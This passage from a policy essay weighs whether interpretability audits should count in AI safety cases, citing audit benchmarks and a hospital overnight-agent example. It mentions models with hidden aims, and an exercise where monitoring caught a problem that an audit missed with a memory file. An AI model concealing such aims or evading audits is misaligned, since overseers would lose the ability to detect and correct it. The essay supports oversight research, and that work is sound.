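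A requirement might also make developers start examining their models earlier. Feakins and colleagues object that most AI safety cases concentrate on deployment. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, not merely because the aircraft didn't crash in tests. A developer that examined its model repeatedly during training could find out when a worrying feature appeared and change the training, which is much harder just before launch.

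The case against using interpretability in a safety case is mostly that the tools aren't ready. Anthropic has used them more publicly than most developers but doesn't base its conclusions mainly on them. They failed to improve predictions in CHIVE, and AuditBench found that they helped on average with only one of four kinds of target. A clean result could reassure a decision-maker more than it should, particularly if she can't assess the methods. The tools also compete for people and time with other safeguards such as monitoring, which caught what the audit had missed in the exercise with the memory file.

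A safety case can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. A developer could satisfy a vague requirement with a long appendix of feature labels. Feakins and colleagues report a similar worry from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that safety cases in general have bad effects on people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

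These objections count heavily against treating a clean interpretability audit as a pass, but much less against requiring developers to run these audits and disclose the results. A regulator could ask for the audit's detection and false-alarm rates on test models built outside the company, and for every serious finding, including those the developer thinks it has explained. Reviewers could then decide how much weight the results deserve.

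If researchers find signs of a hidden aim and can change the model's behaviour by altering the activations involved, the developer should have to explain the finding before release. If they find nothing, monitoring and limits on access should stay as they were. The hospital's contract for the overnight agent could similarly require the supplier to report a bad finding at once and forbid it from using a clean audit to argue for dropping the radiologist's random checks.
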